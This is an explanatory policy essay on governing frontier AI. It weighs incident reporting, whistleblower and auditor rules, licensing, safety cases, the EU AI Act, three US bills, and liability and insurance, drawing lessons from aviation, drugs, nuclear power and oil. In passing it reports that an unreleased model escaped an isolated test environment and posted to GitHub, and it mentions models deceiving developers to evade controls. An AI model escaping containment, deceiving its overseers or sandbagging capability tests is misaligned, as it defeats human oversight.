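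Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of errors and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the hazard. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, does not use the reports against the people who file them, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA took over the job because pilots distrusted an earlier version run by the regulator.

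NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. No one knows how many crashes these reports prevented, because there is no otherwise similar country or airline without them to compare against. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. But it is plausible that the reports prevented some crashes, since airlines and manufacturers want to avoid crashes and often know how to remove a hazard once they hear of it.

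California's law requires much less reporting. It counts theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". One category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. KQED reported that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. An aviation safety officer would want a report of such an escape, but if nobody is hurt, California requires one only if the deception clause applies.

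Other developers could learn the most from an incident but are told the least about it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027, so other developers might wait months for a summary too general to use. California officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but the act does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to pause anything. New York's new office can share reports with other government bodies and has broad power to make rules, so it could demand more detail if the first reports prove useless.

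Secrecy is useful because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it, and because companies disclose more when rivals and plaintiffs cannot read what they disclose. NASA's approach largely addresses these concerns by removing identities and then sending a specific warning to those who need it. A similar system for AI could warn all frontier developers about a failure within days without naming the company or publishing the method.

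### Protecting insiders who speak up

Employees may know what a company leaves out of its reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, 7 percent. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed as a result of speaking up.

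SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who speak up because they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, or has broken the act. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation.

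The protection has gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law protects only reports of legal violations, and a new AI risk may not violate any law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find flaws. The act protects disclosures to managers, the attorney general and federal authorities, but not to journalists.

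### Who pays the auditor

An outside audit could reveal what a company's own reports leave out, if the auditor is willing to report bad news. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where factories had long hired and paid the private firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and technical staff measured some factories again to check the auditors' results. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

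Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also took place under a regulator that could close a factory, which gave owners a reason to fear an honest audit.

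Illinois adopted only part of this design. Its law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. Gujarat's auditors had much the same incentive to be lenient. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

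The audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the framework that the developer wrote, and the state of its internal controls. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The auditor, whom the company hires, may see unredacted documents, but Latham & Watkins report that the developer sends regulators a redacted copy of the audit report. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, may therefore know less than the auditor.

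It is also unclear who will do the audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that the law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in finance but hardly exist for frontier AI. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that Illinois has described a profession that does not exist. California legislators had the same worry. An earlier draft of SB 53 delayed mandatory annual audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, and the final act does not require audits.

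### Promises with and without a regulator behind them

Governments can also ask companies to behave better. The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, but the programme had no explicit penalties for members that ignored them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to show that members improved more slowly than other chemical companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found that toxic air pollution from members' plants, weighted by how harmful each chemical is, was about 16 percent higher than from comparable plants.

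The same two economists found a better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this carries over to AI, voluntary promises should do more to stop a model from breaking into its developer's servers than to stop the developer from releasing a profitable model that helps terrorists.

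Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to inspect each plant and compares the results at private meetings of the industry's chief executives. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, attributes much of INPO's influence to the fear that one more accident would ruin every operator. But INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Nuclear safety improved greatly in those years, but the regulator was also tightening its rules, so how much INPO contributed is uncertain.

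A catastrophe at one AI company would probably bring strict rules for all of them, as it would for nuclear operators. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing business.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord on frontier AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that companies should set up under the accord. They should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for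 getting problems fixed.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. They agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum standards for those controls. They also "will aim" to hold a board committee review by the January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that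 the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Deadlines make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. As in Illinois, the company hires the auditor, and the results go to a committee of its own board, which can order changes but also answers to shareholders who want new products.

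Earlier promises had mixed results. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies on matters such as testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The low figure may partly reflect secrecy about security measures, but a promise that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on companies. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

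The accord has slightly stronger backing than Responsible Care did. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force would do about such a failure. State law may provide stronger enforcement. If a company writes its accord commitments into the safety framework it publishes in California, breaking them becomes a violation that the attorney general can take to court.

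### When information is enough

Information can reduce danger without much help from other tools when the people who receive it would suffer the harm and know how to prevent it. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software has good reason to install the fix, and can do so if it has the staff and enough time before an attack. The information also has to be hard to fake and specific enough to act on. These conditions also hold for airlines that learn of a confusing instruction, and for AI developers that learn how another company's model escaped from a test, at least if the fix is cheap.

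Disclosure usually has to lead to another tool when acting on the information is expensive or mostly benefits other people. Legislators can use incident reports to decide what to require, and prosecutors can use honest audits as evidence. Whether or not the Toxics Release Inventory reduced pollution, it gave King and Lenox the data to test the chemical industry's promises. But someone must have the power to act on the reports. California and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that accurately reports a growing danger and follows a weak framework complies with those laws.

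How much information reduces danger differs across the four pathways. Warnings help potential victims of misuse, but attackers may read them too. For loss of control, developers could learn a lot from reports of near misses while failures are still small, but someone has to be able to stop a model once a report shows that it is dangerous. In a race, publishing one company's progress may push its rivals to hurry. Against a seizure of power, whistleblowers may be the only source of warning, and SB 53 protects them poorly if the plotters are officials. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the outside recipients it names for whistleblower reports are all government authorities.

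## When do binding rules prevent disasters?

A mandate, unlike a disclosure law, can require a developer to stop a dangerous project or take a specific precaution. How well it works depends on what it requires and whether anyone can tell if the developer complies.

### Prescribing a technology, a result or a process

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule tells the company how to act, for instance by requiring a certain type of filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of a pollutant, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the company to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and keep records of whether it follows them.

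Which type fits depends on how similar the companies are and how easily the government can measure results:

| | Companies are similar | Companies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Technology or performance rule | Performance rule |
| Results are hard to measure | Technology rule | Management rule |

If companies are similar, the same device may suit all of them, and an inspector only has to check that it is installed. If officials can measure the result, each company can look for the cheapest way to achieve it. If neither condition holds, the company probably understands its hazards better than the government does, and a management rule is meant to make it use that knowledge.

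Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right of the table. There is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and training methods differ between companies and change quickly. This helps explain why most AI safety laws require a written framework, which is a management rule. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach.

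Management rules can have some effect even though companies may write plans and then ignore them. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, followed about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states that required plans to reduce toxic chemicals. Reported releases fell more in those states than elsewhere, even though some, such as Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out their plans. The effect seems to have faded after about six years, probably because planning led factories to find cheap improvements, which eventually ran out. An AI developer that has to write a plan may likewise make cheap security fixes, but the plan alone gives it little reason to delay a profitable model.

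### Permission first or penalties later

Under licensing, a developer must show that a model is safe enough and get permission before training, using or releasing it. If the law instead sets a duty that officials enforce after release, the developer decides for itself whether the model is safe enough, and officials must later prove a breach. The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear, because only licensing makes the developer wait until the question is settled.

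Thalidomide shows how much reviewing drugs before sale can matter. The sedative caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Under American law at the time, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors abroad discovered the harm. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

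### Drug approval and the cost of delay

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the 1962 law hurt patients overall. The number of new drugs fell from over 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman found no sign that the average quality of new drugs had improved, as it would have if the missing drugs had mostly been useless.

He measured quality by sales, assuming that doctors would find out which drugs did not work and stop prescribing them. Doctors often seem not to have done so. The FDA and outside experts reviewed 3,443 products that had come onto the market before the law and judged 1,051 ineffective. The law was also not the only reason for the decline. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that research productivity in the 1960s fell about sixfold in the United States but also about threefold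 in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked.

Peltzman was right that delays in approving drugs can kill people. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the new system took away at most 56,000. But the deadlines may have made approvals less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

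The value of reviewing an AI model before release is the expected loss from releasing it, multiplied by the chance that reviewers would notice the danger and prevent the loss, minus the cost of the delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, so that the expected loss is $500 million, and that the delay costs $200 million. Reviewers who catch 20 percent of dangerous models save $100 million on average, which is less than the delay costs. Reviewers who catch 80 percent save $400 million, twice what it costs. The same licensing rule can therefore be wasteful or worthwhile, depending on how many dangerous models its reviewers catch.

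### Inspections in California

The best evidence that enforcement works comes from ordinary workplaces. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors go where accidents have happened. But California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The study found no effect on jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

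Workplace injuries are common, easy to count and well understood, so inspectors know which hazards to look for. Catastrophes are rarer and less well understood, and a good record on small accidents is weak evidence that one won't happen. BP's refinery in Texas City had low rates of personal injury before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken those rates for evidence that the refinery's industrial processes were safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated a drop in rude or inaccurate answers as evidence that it could control its models.

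### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test whether it was safe. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

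Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator, and in 1992 required every platform to have a safety case. In this document, the operator identifies what could cause a major accident and argues, with evidence, that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator may not run the platform unless the regulator accepts the document, so the safety case works as a licence as well as a management rule.

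No accident on a British oil platform since the 1988 disaster has killed nearly as many people. That is encouraging, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too, and Britain made many other changes at the same time, such as requiring better shut-off valves. Nobody has a comparison group that could separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of those changes.

A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan and killed 14 people, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, and that reviewers had approved it anyway. Everyone involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades. AI companies are now interested in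 safety cases too, and they could easily start by assuming that their own models are safe.

### Boeing and the borrowed inspector

Regulators often lack the staff to check complicated technology. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has therefore long authorised some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Flying became much safer during that time, so delegating approval does not always fail.

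Approval by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A flight control program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor, contributed to both crashes. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not know this when they approved the aircraft. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also describes a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

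The FAA also hesitated to use its power. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The United States grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

### What AI regulators would need

These regulators did well when they could see the hazard, knew enough to judge it and were willing to say no. California's inspectors could see the hazards and had the power to fine. Kelsey could judge data on a drug's safety and was willing to make the company wait. In Boeing's case, the FAA had the legal power to refuse but lacked some of the relevant facts, and it was reluctant to refuse once aircraft were in service.

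The US government already has something close to the power to refuse an AI launch. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July 2026 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Congress had not passed a licensing law at that point. A company in this position has little way of knowing what it must show to win approval, and the public cannot tell whether a refusal is based on danger or politics. A statute could at least set a standard for approval and give companies a right of appeal.

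Expertise is scarcer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, assess models before release. It concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", and that CAISI would need enough staff and equipment to keep pace with every frontier release. But because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

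### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

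The Act does not require developers to get a license before releasing a model. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks around the time of release. The Commission can later demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

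A recall works for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but it comes too late for an open-weight model because the Commission cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A recall also does not prevent harm inside the company before release.

### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers are considering stronger powers. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could have blocked certain unsafe models, and companies could have challenged a decision in federal court, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators also debated letting the commerce secretary demand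 proof of reasonable precautions. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Three other bills had emerged by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

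| | What the developer must show | To whom | Who can block a model | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model meets safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | The model qualifies for a licence | Independent verification organisations and the regulator | The regulator, by withholding approval | Before release, once the regulator and verifiers are ready |
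| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The developer's own safety framework is adequate and the developer follows it | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department | The July version allowed 180 days for writing the main rules |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release in Targeted News Service. The act is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the Trump administration's informal approvals official.

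The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. In the July version, an under secretary of commerce would license the verification organisations and write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The essay's main complaint is that the bill does too little to set up the office that would carry it out, which is a serious problem because the scheme depends heavily on a competent regulator. The July bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on the same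 subjects, whereas the revised bill sets a minimum that states can exceed. The revised bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. It would include civil penalties and emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use or release. The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions of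 their models.

SAFE is also the first bill to address the speed of AI development directly. Hashim and colleagues quote clauses that would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these clauses would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Some of these pacing powers would be easier to enforce than others. Limits on inputs such as computing power are the easiest to check, because officials can count chips and compare electricity bills. A limit on capabilities is a performance rule, and needs a test that companies cannot deliberately fail to make their progress look slower than it is. A rule on human oversight is a management rule, and someone would have to decide whether an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day is providing meaningful oversight.

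The bill's 18-month delay could defeat its purpose. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028, but Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as summer 2027. Until those measures started, the government would have to rely on emergency orders, and without its own evaluators in the companies it might not learn of a danger in time to issue one. A delay does give the regulator time to hire and to write rules that survive in court, but Congress could shorten it for the pacing powers and for access to companies. California may act sooner, since a report for Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed state powers to cap self-improvement and order shutdowns.

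None of the bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

### The case against licensing

One objection is that companies will take over the system. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have much more at stake than any single voter. AI companies do try to shape the rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

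But companies can also capture weaker systems, and writing their own frameworks is even easier. A coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) gave this reason when it asked the Senate in September to have the government set binding standards. The better response to capture is careful design. After Piper Alpha, Britain took responsibility for safety away from the department that promoted oil. All three American bills would do roughly the opposite by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. If developers can choose and pay their verification organisations, the verifiers will have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors.

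Licensing may also protect established companies from competition, as happened with drugs. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA regulation after 1962 badly reduced the research productivity of small companies, while large ones gained sales from the weaker competition. A size threshold reduces this problem for AI. If a licence costs $5 million, it adds 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million model but 50 percent to that of a $10 million model, so exempting small models protects the companies that would suffer most. The exemption becomes dangerous once better methods make small models as capable as today's large ones. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the July bill let officials adjust its threshold of 10^26 operations, which would help if they noticed the change in time.

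The hardest objection to binding rules to answer is that nobody knows what they should require. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law.

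This avoids freezing bad standards in place, but private verifiers also lack a reliable method for measuring catastrophic risk. Holding them accountable for outcomes gives them only a weak incentive to be careful when the outcome is a rare disaster, because a careless verifier could collect fees for approving dangerous models for years before one of them caused a catastrophe.

A licence is most useful where tests already reveal something about the danger, such as whether a model can break into well-defended computer networks. Where no such test exists, supporters of licensing can argue that a company that cannot show its model is safe should have to wait, because the public should not bear the risk of a failure that could kill millions of people while researchers look for a better test. This argument is strong in principle, but a regulator that has no good test and faces a company with billions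 of dollars at stake may well approve the model on weak evidence, and the approval would then reassure people who ought to be worried. A limit on computing power is cruder, but officials can at least check whether a company obeys it.

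## When can liability and insurance do the work of a rule?

Nobody is sure what a safety rule for frontier AI should require. Liability partly avoids this problem because a company that must pay for the harm it causes chooses its own precautions.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) assumes that a company chooses its spending on precaution, x, to minimise x + p(x)h, where h is the harm from an accident and p(x) is the chance of one, which falls as spending rises. Suppose a flaw in an AI product has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, the flaw costs it $2 million on average, so it will buy a $1 million fix. It will not buy a $3 million fix, and in this model it shouldn't, because the fix costs more than it saves.

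Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Strict liability is easier to apply to a new technology, because the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. A court applying the negligence rule must also decide which precautions were reasonable, the question that regulators cannot answer. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care with each model pays nothing for any harm that still occurs, so it may release too many models.

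### Liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. One is whether companies or officials know more about the risk. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability.

Another is whether the company could pay for all the harm. For a catastrophe it probably couldn't, which favours regulation.

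The company may also escape a lawsuit, for instance because nobody can trace the harm to it. If an open-weight model helped somebody design a pathogen, there might be no record of it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that people often do not sue over small losses, even when those losses add up to a large total.

Finally, administrative cost usually favours liability for rare accidents, because courts cost money only when somebody is harmed, while regulators must be paid every year. But supervising about five frontier developers would be cheap compared with settling a million claims after a disaster.

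*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, since neither works perfectly. Legal scholars disagree about which should lead for AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives tort law the main role.

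### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Liability can change how a dangerous industry behaves. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limits on what shipowners had to pay for a spill, and removed those limits for gross negligence or violations of federal safety rules. It also required owners to prove they could pay. While lawmakers were debating tougher liability, Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to nearly all American ports.

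Spills in American waters fell sharply in the following years. The act also required new tankers to have double hulls, but it phased out single-hull tankers over 25 years, so the new hulls cannot explain much of the early improvement. A National Research Council committee, in *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), gave part of the credit to shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill would cost them and part to stricter inspections. Nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

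Shell's decision also shows how liability can backfire. When a rich company leaves a dangerous business, the work may go to a smaller one with less to lose.

### When the company cannot pay

Suppose an AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But a developer worth only $20 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $200 million and it rejects the precaution. The precaution would make financial sense for the developer only if it were worth at least $50 billion.

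Some AI developers are rich enough to pay large damages. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups are less able to pay, since their assets are mostly software and staff. But no company could pay for the worst disasters. US agencies value a life at about $13 million when they assess safety rules, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion in deaths alone.

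Companies can also shield their assets from liability. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A large AI company could similarly shield its assets by moving its riskiest work into a thinly funded subsidiary, unless the law also held the parent company liable.

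### Four proposed repairs

The table applies the main proposals to the same developer. It assumes that courts, insurers and officials all estimate the risk correctly.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of skipping the precaution | Does the developer buy it for $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 million | No |
| Strict liability plus $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $400 million | No |
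| Strict liability plus punitive damages of $8 billion after a smaller incident that has a 10 percent chance of happening | $1 billion | Yes |
| Government insurance for a fee equal to the expected harm | $1 billion | Yes |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, for which American law already imposes strict liability. Strict liability would help victims who cannot prove that a developer was careless, but it would not give the developer more money to pay them.

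When a company's assets are limited, strict liability can lead to less care than negligence. Suppose a different precaution costs $150 million and halves the 1 percent risk. Under strict liability, it would reduce the developer's expected loss from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, a developer that took this reasonable precaution would owe nothing, so it would avoid the full $200 million expected loss and buy the precaution. Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which precautions are reasonable.

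**Punitive damages.** Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the larger, uninsurable disaster the developer had risked. In the table, the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets by $80 billion, which is an expected uncovered loss of $800 million. If a smaller incident has a 10 percent chance of happening, punitive damages of $8 billion would make the developer bear that expected loss before any catastrophe happens.

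The proposal works only if the same precaution prevents both the small incident and the disaster. If a $50 million patch prevented only the small incident, the developer would buy the patch and skip the precaution that would prevent the disaster. Weil acknowledges that companies might "eliminate warning shots", and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. A jury would therefore have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and how much each precaution would reduce it.

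The awards might not survive appeal, either. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Alaska spill, but in 2008 the Supreme Court cut that to about $500 million, the same amount as the victims' compensation. That ruling concerned maritime law, but in a 2003 case involving the insurer State Farm, the Court said the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages ten or more times as large as the compensation. An $8 billion award after a $100 million AI incident would be 80 times the compensation.

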